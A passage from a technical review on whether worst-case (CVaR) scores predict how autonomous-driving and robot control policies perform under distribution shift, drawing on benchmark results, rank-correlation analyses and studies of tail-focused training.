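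The problem is particularly clear on NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark that shows a policy one moment from a recorded drive and scores its plan for the next four seconds. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes the standard NAVSIM test set as largely saturated, with the best methods above 90 out of 100. In *DriveZero* (2026), a planner that receives the true scene scores 95.8, higher than the recorded human driver's 94.8.

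### Changing five factors separately and together

*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) tested camera-based policies in VISTA, a simulator that renders new views from recorded drives. The tests varied the scene (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day and type of road user (cars or animals). Most of the policies learned from rural drives on dry summer days. A test drive counted as a success if the policy completed 200 steps, or just under seven seconds, without leaving the road or ending early for another reason.

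The policies differed mainly in how they processed images. Some used a convolutional network (CNN), which scans for local patterns, and some used a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to each other. Others used visual features from BLIP-2, CLIP or DINO, which are large networks already trained on general image collections.

| Policy | No change | One factor changed | Two changed | Three changed |
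|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 100 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 |
| Vision transformer | 100 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| Vision transformer, 16 frames | 61.0 | 60.5 | 46.3 | 36.9 |
| Vision transformer with BLIP-2 | 100 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 |

Three of these policies succeeded in every drive under the original conditions, so their average scores there don't show which is best. After a single change, their success rates were 41%, 63% and 89%. The average under the original conditions can even be misleading. The transformer that processed 16 frames at a time succeeded in only 61% of drives under those conditions, but it did much better than the CNN after one change.

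The pretrained features made the biggest difference. The policy using DINO features had an average success rate of 84% across the changed conditions and needed about 40 milliseconds per decision. The BLIP-2 policy was slightly more robust but took more than two seconds per decision, far too long for driving.

In Mallak and Maalouf's tests, increasing the training set from 5 recorded summer drives to 14 raised performance by 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. The larger gain they report, 11.8 points, comes from a comparison that also switches from spring to summer drives. Training on several kinds of conditions helped where a policy was weakest. For example, adding night drives raised the BLIP-2 policy's success rate in cities by day from 60.6% to 70.1%.

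Moving from the country to the city lowered success by 31% on average, as did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by 10%, and rain lowered it by 7%. The losses from single changes don't simply add up when changes are combined. Changing both scene and time reduced success by 29%, less than either change alone, while changing from spring to summer and from day to night reduced it by 81%.

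Oddly, the BLIP-2 policy succeeded less often in a dry city by day (60.6% of drives) than in a rainy city (80.7%) or a city at night (84.8%). Perhaps rain and darkness remove distracting detail, but the rainy city may also have been an easier road, because VISTA works from recordings and the study doesn't match locations the way Fail2Drive does. The study's averages for one, two and three changes also cover different conditions, which explains why the policy seems to recover at three changes. That average comes from just three conditions, including a winter setting in which the policy succeeded 98.7% of the time.

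A developer can't test rain and darkness separately and infer the result for a rainy night. A worst-case test over a set of conditions also has to include their combinations, and the hardest combination may not be the one that looks hardest to a person.

### Policies that fail simple turns

A policy can also cause a shift through its own driving. Small errors take the car to positions and angles that the human driver in the training data never reached. NAVSIM measures this poorly because it tests plans from recorded moments, or from views close to them.

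*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 269 turns from three closed-loop simulators, which reconstruct real streets and let the policy drive continuously. Six released policies passed an average of 36% of these tests. Four of them planned 86% to 95% of turns successfully on NAVSIM, even though its rule for passing was stricter.

| Policy | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim turns passed (%) | Odyssey turns passed (%) | HUGSIM turns passed (%) |
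|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| garage | 88.6 | 54 | 41 | 51 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9 | 33 | 68 |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13 | 38 | 54 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | 66 | 28 | 42 |
| Recorded human drive | 94.6 | 100 | 89 | 88 |

Across the five released policies with a NAVSIM score, the rank correlation between that score and turns passed is 0.1 on AlpaSim, 0.4 on Odyssey and 0.1 on HUGSIM. Five policies are too few to rule out a relationship, and UniAD's NAVSIM score comes from a different version. The gaps are still hard to dismiss, since DrivoR has the highest NAVSIM score and passes 13% of the AlpaSim turns, while garage scores five points lower and passes 54%.

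Only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with another vehicle that the policy caused. Usually the car left the road, never took the turn or stalled. To find out why, Gao and colleagues intervened in individual drives. Rotating the car by four degrees at the entrance to a junction made it fail between a fifth and a third of the turns that it otherwise passed, while shifting it sideways by five centimetres made almost no difference. Correcting each plan for the car's heading error, typically by less than two degrees, made about half of the failed turns succeed. The policies can plan a turn, but they don't correct small heading errors soon enough.

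A closed-loop average can also hide differences in how well policies handle turns. WA-JEPA and garage both score 0.46 overall on HUGSIM, but WA-JEPA passes 68% of the turns and garage passes 51%. Most HUGSIM scenarios contain inserted traffic, so the overall score mainly measures how a policy reacts to other vehicles. Policies passed 64% of turns on simulators that their developers had used for training or reporting results, compared with 36% on other simulators. A high average may therefore partly reflect the developers' familiarity with the test.

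Other studies also found differences between open-loop tests, which score a policy's plans, and closed-loop tests, which score its actual driving. In *Driving on Memory* (2026), policies without cameras fell much further behind a camera-based one in closed-loop tests than in open-loop tests. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) retrained two policies on simulated near-collisions. One of them, UniAD, improved substantially in open-loop tests but only modestly in closed-loop tests.

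### Rare events and edited scenes

Gao and colleagues cite NavSafe-∞, a benchmark by Bao, Ruan and colleagues (2026) that covers 28 kinds of uncommon, safety-critical event. According to Gao and colleagues, the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%, and higher open-loop scores did not reliably lead to better results. The rule-based planner's lead may come partly from perception, because such planners often receive the true positions of other road users instead of camera images. *AutoAgent0* reports that eight learned policies, run without the paper's supervising system, had success rates of 21% to 51% on the same benchmark's 280 scenarios.

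DrivoR is the best of those eight, as its high NAVSIM score suggests. It does far worse in *ExceptionDrive* (2026), which pairs original road scenes with copies edited to contain a hazard and checks whether the planner's new plan avoids it. DrivoR avoided the hazard in only 4.9% of cases, the lowest rate among seven planners, while the much older ST-P3 had the highest, at 21.0%. The same policy can therefore rank first under one shift and last under another, and no single average of its ordinary driving can predict both results.

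### Displacement error and human judgement

The simplest average in common use is displacement error, the mean distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with human judgements of safety on 151 difficult scenes from Waymo's recordings. In the paper's method, FluidTest, annotators see both paths and judge whether the planned one introduces a danger that the human's path did not. Software then assigns each danger to one of 32 categories, and people review the unclear cases.

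| Planner | Mean displacement over 5 seconds | Scenes with an added danger |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% |

The planner closest to the human path added dangers most often, and the one furthest from it did so least often. Displacement error ignores the direction of a deviation, as in Aich and colleagues' example of the two merges. For any one planner, larger errors tended to go with more danger, but the relationship weakened when Sun and colleagues compared planners with each other, as a ranking must. Waymo's own score, based on people's ratings of sample paths, was no better, and even among the plans with the highest ratings, 40% added a danger.

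Three planners are too few to establish a general rule, and a random order would reverse the displacement ranking one time in six. VMA and RAP differ by only about three scenes. The team also built VMA, and had to rebuild Poutine because its code was not public. The judgements also depend on the annotators' training, since three researchers agreed on 79% of scenes but annotators from outside the project were less consistent.

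Sun and colleagues also found that five planners tested on NAVSIM failed mostly in different scenes. The scenes with a score of zero overlapped by only 17% to 44% between any two planners. A fixed list of hard scenes chosen from one planner's failures will therefore miss many of another's.

### How far apart two averages need to be

The five later policies in *AutoAgent0* allow a better check of Fail2Drive's average on ordinary routes. Across 12 learned policies, the rank correlation between the harmonic means on ordinary and altered routes is 0.91. Among the nine that score above 70 on ordinary routes, it is 0.78, compared with 0.4 for the original four. The ordinary average can therefore still help predict the ranking of strong policies on altered routes, though its usefulness depends more on how far apart their scores are than on how high they are.

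Those nine policies form 36 pairs. In 20 of them, the ordinary scores are within ten points of each other, and 5 of those 20 pairs reverse order on the altered routes. The other 16 pairs have larger gaps, and only one reverses. In that pair, PlanT 2.0 is ahead of AlignDrive by 11 points on ordinary routes and behind by less than one on altered routes.

The ten-point threshold comes from one simulator and one mix of alterations, so it is not universal. But a developer with 20 candidate policies could reasonably use an ordinary average to discard the weakest, provided that the average comes from closed-loop drives on routes that nobody used for training or tuning. If the last two or three policies are only a few points apart, or all close to the maximum, the average gives little reason to prefer one. The developer then needs to count their failures and drive them under the changes they are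 likely to meet.

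## Direct comparisons of tail scores and average scores as predictors

Few studies have tested whether the worst runs of the final candidate policies can predict which will cope best with new conditions when their averages are almost the same. The closest is an experiment with a walking robot, in which a worst-case score predicted the order of the real results better than the simulator's average did, though for a small number of policies. Most other comparisons use stress tests, collision rates or weighted averages, with mixed results. None of them ranks driving policies by the CVaR of whole runs and then checks that ranking under shifted conditions.

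### Walking policies on a humanoid robot

In reinforcement learning, the average reward usually rises, then levels off but keeps fluctuating. Training therefore produces many checkpoints, or saved versions of the policy, with similar rewards, and engineers tend to choose one by trying several on the robot. Khor and Weng looked for a simulator score that could replace this trial and error. They took checkpoints from two training runs for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ranked them by their average reward on the real robot. They measured how well several simulator scores predicted that ranking.

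In the undisturbed test, 13 checkpoints stepped in place, and their training reward had a negative rank correlation with the real results. Average reward in a second simulator, set up to match the laboratory, predicted the real results slightly better than an adversarial test in which a separately trained attacker pushed on each checkpoint's joints and body, but both correlations were below 0.25. The worst-case score is the lowest average reward within a chi-square ball of size $k$ around the matching simulator's results. Its correlation reached 0.55 at $k = 2.5$ and was never lower than that of the simulator's average.

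In the disturbed test, the robot walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees using each of five checkpoints. The simulator applied forces of up to 20 newtons to the ankles and feet instead of including these objects. Khor and Weng scored this test with nearly the original reward and also with a "stability" reward, which measures only how upright and steady the torso is.

| Test on the real robot | Checkpoints | Simulator average | Worst-case score |
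|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed, original reward | 13 | below 0.25 | up to 0.55 |
| Disturbed, original reward | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Disturbed, stability reward | 5 | −0.3 | up to 0.9 |
| Disturbed, stability reward, simulator without added forces | 5 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

With 13 checkpoints, a random order would reach 0.55 about once in 40 times. That would be fairly good evidence if $k$ had been fixed beforehand, but 0.55 is the best result from a range of values, and a developer can't know which value is best before testing the real robot. With five checkpoints, a random order reaches 0.9 once in 24 times and 0.3 about once in three.

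The choice of reward also mattered more than the choice between average and worst-case scores. For the same five checkpoints and simulator, ranking by average score matched the ranking by real results exactly under the original reward, but the two rankings had a weak negative correlation under the stability reward.

Finally, the score takes its worst case over time steps rather than whole runs, because each data point is the reward at a single time step. If a robot falls in 1% of its runs and each fall takes up 1% of a run, falls account for only one time step in 10,000, while a slight but constant wobble affects nearly all of them. The equivalent score for a car would respond more to jerky steering than to a rare crash.

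### A theorem that fails when the simulator is exact

Khor and Weng also claim to prove that their score ranks two policies correctly at least as often as the simulator's average does, for any $k$ and however poor the simulator is, but policies A and B are a counterexample. A's mean cost is 1.99 and B's is 2.40, so if the simulator matches the road exactly, its average always correctly puts A first. In a chi-square ball of size 0.1, the worst means are 5.1 for A and 3.0 for B, so the worst-case score always wrongly puts B first. It makes the same error for any ball larger than 0.0026.

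The proof has several errors. Let $p$ be the real distribution, $q$ the simulator's and $\rho$ the worst-case one. Khor and Weng first argue that results vary less under $\rho$ than under $q$. For policy A they vary more, because the worst case raises the crash rate from 1% to 4.1%, which doubles the standard deviation from 9.85 to 19.7.

The next step would fail even if the spread did shrink. For some constant $b$, the proof limits the error of each estimate by its spread:

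$$|E_p[C]-E_q[C]| \le b\,\sigma_q, \qquad |E_p[C]-E_\rho[C]| \le b\,\sigma_\rho$$

It then concludes from $\sigma_\rho \le \sigma_q$ that the error on the right is no larger than the error on the left. But a smaller upper limit on the error doesn't imply a smaller error. An estimate with a limit of 10 can be off by 1, while another with a limit of 5 is off by 4. With an exact simulator, the error on the left is zero, while the worst-case estimate for A is off by 3.1.

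The last step in the argument is that the difference between the two worst-case scores has the right sign more often because it varies less around its average. This step has a similar flaw, because if that average has the wrong sign, less variation makes the ranking wrong more often. Khor and Weng themselves observe that the worst-case distribution isn't necessarily closer to the real one.

The worst-case score can still be a better predictor than the mean under other shifts, such as the one that makes bad runs ten times as common, so experiments are needed to measure how often each score predicts better.

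### What a penalty for spread measures

By the chi-square formula, Khor and Weng's score is roughly the mean reward minus a penalty of √k standard deviations. At $k = 2.5$ the penalty is 1.6 standard deviations, but the formula slightly overstates it for a ball this large, and the exact figure would be about 1.3 if rewards were normally distributed. The size of the penalty may explain why the score helped. Checkpoints from the flat part of a training curve have similar average rewards, so a score with a large penalty ranks them mainly by how consistent their rewards are. That consistency could well carry over to a real robot better than small differences in average reward.

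Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*, explicitly recommend such a penalty. They propose scoring a policy by its average minus a multiple of its spread, with the user choosing the multiple. For example, a robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise can have the same average as one that always cooks a decent breakfast, though most people would prefer the second. They ran each policy 256 times in simulations of a four-legged robot and a running one, and some training methods with lower averages gave much more consistent results. But the noise was the same in training and evaluation, so these experiments don't show whether the score predicts performance after a shift.

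The penalized score also depends on how spread is measured. Flageat and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the results from their own median, because a few outliers hardly affect it. For driving, the outliers are the crashes. More than half of A's runs have the same cost, as do more than half of B's, so this measure is zero for both policies and the penalized score is just the mean. Standard deviation and CVaR both respond to A's crashes, but only standard deviation penalizes unusually good runs.

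A related argument for caution comes from the theory of choosing between options using a fixed set of data. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare rules that rank options by

$$\text{average reward} + \frac{a}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations of that option. A pessimistic rule has a negative $a$, an optimistic rule has a positive one, and the plain average has $a = 0$. All three have nearly the same guarantee for the hardest problems, but each can do much better than the others on some problems. The pessimistic rule is usually the best choice when there are many options and only some have plenty of data. With 20 options, of which a random subset is well tested, its error limit is lower than the optimistic rule's in at least 95% of cases.

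This is a reason to distrust policies with few test runs, but not to prefer policies with mild failures. If all candidates drive the same number of runs, each gets the same adjustment, and all three rules give the same ranking.

### Driving planners in new cities

In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the data for a comparison on driving. They converted drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco into 1,182 scenarios for the nuPlan simulator. These scenarios contain many more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's own. The team tested five planners on them without retraining. PDM-Closed is rule-based, CaRL was trained by reinforcement learning, and the other three were trained mainly by imitation.

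In a separate stress test, Canevaro and colleagues disturbed the car's acceleration and steering. One kind of disturbance was independent at every step, and the other was correlated over time, so that an error typically lasted about half a second, as it might in a crosswind. They still scored each planner by its average over all scenarios.

The table shows results with replayed traffic. "Home" is nuPlan's usual validation set, and the noise is the strongest level of the correlated kind.

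| Planner | Home average | Home average with noise | Average in new cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.87 | 87.08 | 72.57 |
| PLUTO | 92.88 | 63.39 | 36.74 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 70.45 | 48.07 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 52.90 | 37.49 |
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 42.69 | 34.00 |

Canevaro and colleagues don't report rank correlations, so those given here were calculated from their tables, which cover only five planners. The ordinary average score on the home set has a rank correlation of 0.7 with the planners' order in the new cities, and the average with noise added has a rank correlation of 0.9. The improvement comes entirely from one pair, PLUTO and PDM-Closed. PLUTO leads by 0.04 points on the home set but falls behind when either kind of noise is added, even at the mildest level, and it also does worse in the new cities.

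With reactive traffic, the advantage disappears: both scores give 0.8, because noise leaves the home order unchanged. PDM-Closed leads PLUTO by 0.06 points without noise and by 6 points with it, yet PLUTO scores higher in the new cities, 63.03 to 49.95. The noise test therefore ranked this pair incorrectly with reactive traffic, although it ranked the same pair correctly with non-reactive traffic.

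The results also differ between cities. These are the rank correlations for replayed traffic:

| City | Scenarios | Home average | Home average with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sindelfingen | 490 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Stuttgart | 206 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Munich | 205 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| San Francisco | 180 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Berlin | 101 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

In Sindelfingen, which supplies two fifths of the scenarios, neither score predicts much beyond CaRL's first place. Elsewhere, both predict the planners' order well. A random order of five planners reaches a rank correlation of 0.7 about 12% of the time and 0.9 about 4% of the time, so these figures can't establish that one score is a better predictor than the other.

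The noise test is clearly useful for separating the top three planners, which score within about one point of each other on the home set but are spread over 24 points under noise, with CaRL clearly ahead. CaRL also wins by a wide margin in the new cities with replayed traffic. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that random exploration during training taught CaRL to recover from errors. Its training reward is also close to nuPlan's score, which may help it on any test that uses that score.

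*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), a study of robot arms, found no advantage for shifted tests. It compares two predictors of the published real-world rankings of five checkpoints: the standard simulator score, and the success rate under selected altered conditions that a reference policy could handle. Each predictor puts eight of the ten pairs in the right order.

### Collision rates as predictors

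A policy's collision rate is a failure probability, so it counts as a tail measure even though it doesn't distinguish mild crashes from severe ones. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for eight driving models on both NAVSIM, an open-loop test, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop one. It checked how well NAVSIM's overall score and each of its parts predicted the models' ranking by driving score on Bench2Drive.

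| NAVSIM score | Rank correlation with driving score |
|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 |

The safety measures most directly related to crashes were the worst predictors. The product of the drivable-area and progress scores alone predicted the ranking as well as the overall score did, so the collision score did not improve the prediction.

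Failure rates may still be informative. The collision scores range only from 97.8% to 99.5%, so small errors can change their order. One model, SafeDrive, has the best collision score but only the fifth-best driving score. Without it, the collision score's correlation rises to about 0.7 and the overall score's to 0.96. Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop largely to penalties for slow driving, but they also say that their version of the driving score reports slow driving separately, so the cause is uncertain.

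More importantly, the collision rate was tested as a predictor of the driving score, which is itself an average and rewards finishing the route. A measure of collisions could predict collisions well even if it predicts this score poorly, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that.

*iPad* (2025) found a similar pattern across 20 checkpoints of the driving policy it introduces. The overall score and the progress score from recorded drives correlated positively with closed-loop driving performance, while the collision and time-to-collision scores correlated negatively. The suggested explanation is that the recorded traffic didn't react to the car, so a plan that relied on another driver giving way was counted as a crash.

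Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Leaderboard* that a policy can also have a low collision rate because it plans to drive only a short distance, and so rarely reaches a pedestrian whether or not it notices one. To test whether policies respond to pedestrians, they removed pedestrians from real camera images and compared each policy's plans with and without them. Six policies produced 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the person would be. Adding the pedestrian led to genuine avoidance in only 15 of them. DiffusionDrive, one of the six, planned about half the distance that the human driver covered.

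Correlations between the policies' leaderboard ranks and their behaviour near pedestrians at a new site were at most 0.43 in absolute value, but six policies are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. In the image tests, the order of the policies by planned distance was the same in Boston and Singapore, but the results for sensitivity to danger, which matter most for safety, did not transfer. These tests are based on plans made from still images, so they can't show whether a policy would have braked later.

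### Errors weighted by uncertainty

Aich and colleagues tried to predict closed-loop driving from recorded drives by giving more weight to moments when a policy is unsure. They measured uncertainty by running the same input through the network several times, each time switching off a random part of it. If the outputs vary a lot, the uncertainty $u$ is high. Their score is

$$\mathrm{UWE} = \sum_t \beta_t\,E\!\left[u^{\gamma}\,\ell_t\right]$$

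where each $\ell_t$ is an ordinary error, such as the difference from the human's steering, and the $\beta_t$ are tuned weights.

Across 82 models, this score had a correlation of 0.69 with CARLA's driving score, 0.08 (about 13%) higher than that of the best earlier offline measure. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the uncertainty estimates came from several separately trained networks. These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the points follow a straight line, so they aren't directly comparable with rank correlations.

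UWE is a weighted mean, not a tail score. CVaR gives extra weight to the worst runs, whereas UWE gives it to the moments when the policy is most uncertain, including those it handles well. A policy that is confidently wrong, such as one that mistakes a painted wall for a road, could therefore get a good UWE score.

The 82 models also differed more than a developer's finalists would. Many were the same networks at different stages of training, and Aich and colleagues widened the range of quality by switching off 10% to 30% of the network in some models during the drive. They don't report tuning the weights on one set of models and testing them on another, so the gain may be smaller on new models.

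Tests on small robot vehicles gave mixed results. In short indoor scenarios with traffic lights and moving toys, the uncertainty-weighted error had the highest correlation with every measure of driving. On a longer outdoor route, it best predicted the success rate, but the unweighted error better predicted the driving score.

### Choosing classifiers by their worst class

The largest comparison between average and worst-case selection comes from machine learning outside robotics. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models to classify images, text and medical data. They measured success by accuracy in the worst group, where a group combines a label, such as the presence of disease in a chest X-ray, with an attribute, such as the patient's demographic group. They studied which checkpoint to keep when the attributes are unknown, so a developer can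 measure accuracy only for each label, or "class".

The table shows how far each rule's worst-group accuracy fell below that of an ideal choice made with full knowledge of the test results, averaged over six datasets.

| Keep the checkpoint with the highest | Loss in worst-group accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in the worst class | 1.8 |
| Average of the accuracies in each class | 2.7 |
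| Overall accuracy | 15.0 |

The worst-class rule, which takes the worst case over a set of classes, clearly beat the ordinary average, but counting every class equally gave most of the same improvement. Overall accuracy, the ordinary average, did badly because common classes dominated it. A driving team could similarly give rural roads at night the same weight as motorways by day.

The comparison also favours the worst-class rule, because the target is a worst case too. It shows that a worst-case score predicts a closely related one, not that it predicts average performance in a new place. The benefit also varied in size. On one set of chest X-rays, the overall-accuracy rule lost 30.9 points and the worst-class rule lost 0.4, but on a set of cat and dog pictures the losses were 1.9 and 1.5. Models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that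 a larger share of their predictions of at least one class was wrong. The equivalent for a car might be more braking for hazards that aren't there.

### When CVaR and the mean have to agree

On many existing benchmarks, comparing CVaR with the mean would be pointless because the two can't produce different rankings. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes the case in which the worst share α of runs contains every imperfect run and some perfect ones. If a perfect run has cost $c_0$, then

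$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = c_0 + \frac{E[C]-c_0}{\alpha}$$

When the cost of an ordinary run, $c_0$, is the same for all policies, the policy with the lower mean cost always has the lower CVaR. Policies A and B rank in opposite orders by mean cost and by CVaR at the 5% level only because $c_0$ is 1 for A and 2 for B.

If a policy can only pass or fail each test, its CVaR is the failure rate divided by α when that rate is below α. At higher failure rates, CVaR is at its maximum for every policy. All seven policies first tested on Fail2Drive failed at least 15% of the ordinary routes, so their CVaR at 5% would be identical if routes were scored only as pass or fail. CVaR can add information to the failure rate only if failures differ in severity or successful runs differ in quality.

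### The experiment still missing

A direct test would start with many driving policies, including some with nearly equal averages. Each policy would drive the same home scenarios, and the researchers would give every run a cost that distinguishes a scrape from a serious crash. They would then compute the mean, the failure probability and the CVaR at levels chosen in advance. They could also add the worst slice by weather and road type, as Li and colleagues do for classifiers, and a stress test that uses the same total number of runs.

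The researchers would then test the policies in conditions not used for training or scoring, such as another city, a wet road or a car with worn brakes. They would compare each score's ranking of the policies with the average cost and the frequency of serious crashes in those conditions. They would need both results because a tail score might predict crashes better than an average score does but predict average cost worse. Repeating the comparison with different samples of runs from the original conditions would show how much of a tail score's error comes from having too few bad runs.

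The number of policies matters as much as the number of runs. By a standard approximation, reliably distinguishing a rank correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.9 could take about 50 policies, though fewer may be enough because both scores are computed on the same policies. Fifty checkpoints from one training run wouldn't count as 50 independent policies, since they share most of their weaknesses.

A small first comparison would need no new simulations, because Canevaro and colleagues have already run five planners on both nuPlan's home scenarios and the new cities. The simulator scores each scenario separately, so anyone with those scores could rank the planners by CVaR on the home scenarios and compare that ranking with the one from the new cities. Because nuPlan's scores can't fall below zero, the analyst might also have to choose a larger α or add a measure of severity, such as collision speed.

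## What training on the worst cases shows

Researchers have rarely ranked finished policies by their worst runs, but they have trained policies on such runs for about a decade, which gives indirect evidence about tail scores. If lowering the tail cost in one simulator also improves behaviour under other conditions, the tail contains information that also applies to those conditions. Papers often conflate three claims: that training on the tail lowers the tail cost in the same simulator, that it lowers costs when a physical parameter changes within the training range, and that it helps under a change nobody planned for. The third would matter most on the road but has the weakest support.

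### How training uses the worst runs

Domain randomisation draws new physical parameters, such as mass and friction, for each training run and trains the policy to raise its average reward across all runs. In each round, *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) draws 240 sets of parameters, simulates one run with each, and updates the policy only on the runs with the lowest rewards, usually the worst 10%. If it keeps every run, EPOpt is ordinary domain randomisation, so comparing the two settings isolates the effect of training on only the worst runs.

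EPOpt is one of several methods known as CVaR policy gradients. In the basic version, the software simulates $N$ runs, finds the reward $\hat q$ that marks off the worst share α, and changes the policy's weights θ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le \hat q}(R_i-\hat q)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of run $i$, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in situation $s$. For runs below the threshold, $R_i-\hat q$ is negative, so the update makes the actions in those runs less likely. A run exactly at the threshold has no effect.

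*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) shows how training only on the worst share α of runs can stop learning. If more than a share α of runs end with the same lowest reward, that reward becomes the threshold, every selected run contributes nothing to the update, and the policy stops changing. nuPlan's score could cause this problem because it gives every serious failure a zero.

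Greenberg and colleagues call the underlying problem "blindness to success" and demonstrate it in a maze. The short path passes a guard, who is present in 20% of runs and deducts 32 points on average, while a longer path avoids the guard. During training, the agent took the long path in up to half of its runs. None of those runs was among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned to prefer the long path.

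The proposed remedy, CeSoR, first learns from all runs, then gradually narrows to the worst fraction α of them, which it reaches after 80% of the training. It also uses a cross-entropy sampler to make difficult conditions more common, and importance weights to correct for the oversampling. In the maze, the gradual narrowing and the sampler worked only when used together.

### Tail cost in the same simulator

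Greenberg and colleagues also tested CeSoR in a driving game, in which a car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds. The leader makes an emergency stop in about 4% of runs, and training targeted the worst 1%. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the other methods'. Its car kept a longer distance from the leader and avoided the rare accidents that a policy trained on the average had. But the basic CVaR method did worse than training on the average, even by CVaR. Training on the tail can therefore lower the tail cost in the same simulator, but only if the training method finds the better behaviour.

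*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) trained a physical one-tenth-scale car directly on an outdoor course. Several neural networks each predict the distribution of future rewards. The software pools these predictions and trains the policy to maximise their CVaR, so disagreement between the networks counts as risk. The car starts with a low speed limit, which rises as the predictions become more certain.

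With RACER, the car crashed twice during training and reached 3.32 metres per second. With SAC, a standard algorithm that maximises average reward, it crashed four times and reached 2.92. These six crashes are weak evidence that RACER is safer, since two equally safe methods would give a split at least this favourable to RACER about a third of the time.

In simulation on bumpy ground, RACER had 100 rollovers in 250,000 training steps, compared with 363 for SAC, and its final policy was slightly faster. Part of the gain came from the gradual speed limit; without it, RACER had 152 rollovers. WCSAC, an earlier CVaR method, had 445, more than SAC. It assumes that future rewards follow a normal distribution, which can't represent a small, separate cluster of crashes. These counts come from training, so they don't show how the finished policies would cope with a new surface.

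### Parameter changes inside the trained range

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested EPOpt on a simulated one-legged robot that hops forward. Policies trained with a single body mass fell over when the mass changed even slightly. An EPOpt policy trained on masses centred on 6 did well at almost every mass from 3 to 9. This comparison mainly shows the benefit of varying the mass during training.

A second experiment varied mass, friction, joint damping and inertia, and compared training on the worst 10% of runs with training on all of them. The policy trained on the worst runs worked over a wider range of masses and frictions, and its poorer runs were clearly better than the other policy's. Training on a smaller share of runs made the results more consistent but slightly lowered the average reward. This is the most direct support for tail training when conditions stay within the range used in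 training, though it comes from a hopping robot.

The dual form of CVaR explains part of this result, but its guarantee at the 10% level covers only conditions that made up at least 10% of the training runs. This excludes the edges of the range. For example, robots with a mass above 8 made up only about 7% of the training distribution, so the guarantee would not cover a developer who used only those robots.

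Covering a condition in training doesn't guarantee good performance there. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared three widely used algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, on 18 simulated control tasks. They trained each without domain randomisation and with four increasingly wide ranges, the widest varying mass from 0.5 to 1.8 times its normal value. All three could benefit from randomisation, but none had a consistent advantage.

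Wider ranges did not reliably help either, even when they included the test conditions. In one task, training on a narrow range worked well in conditions outside it. Hamed and colleagues explain that a wide range makes the task harder to learn and leaves less practice in each part of the range. Their transfer results use the best training run for each setting, so a typical run may do worse. None of the three algorithms trains on the tail, so the study can't show whether a tail objective would have worked better with wide ranges.

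### Changes outside the trained range

Rajeswaran and colleagues also trained a policy with the mass fixed at 6 while the other parameters varied. It still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when the mass also varied in training. They compared it only with a policy trained on a single simulator, so the benefit may have come from domain randomisation rather than from the focus on the tail.

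In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) prepared robots for unknown changes by training them against an adversary that pushes on parts of the body. Their method, RARL, first trains the robot's policy to earn more reward against a fixed adversary, then trains the adversary to reduce that reward against a fixed policy, and repeats. They argue that such pushes can stand in for simulator errors, since extra friction also acts as a force against the motion.

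Simulated robots trained with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) coped better than ordinarily trained ones when their mass or the friction changed, although neither mass nor friction had varied in training. This is evidence that RARL can help outside the range of conditions seen in training, but the tests did not include driving. Without disturbances, the best RARL policy earned 8% more reward than the best ordinary policy on one walking task and 0.7% less on a hopping task, so ordinary performance did not suffer much.

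RARL doesn't optimise CVaR exactly. Chow and colleagues' equivalence requires a limit on how much the adversary changes probabilities, whereas RARL limits the force of the adversary's pushes. If the force limit is too high, learning becomes unstable or the task becomes impossible.

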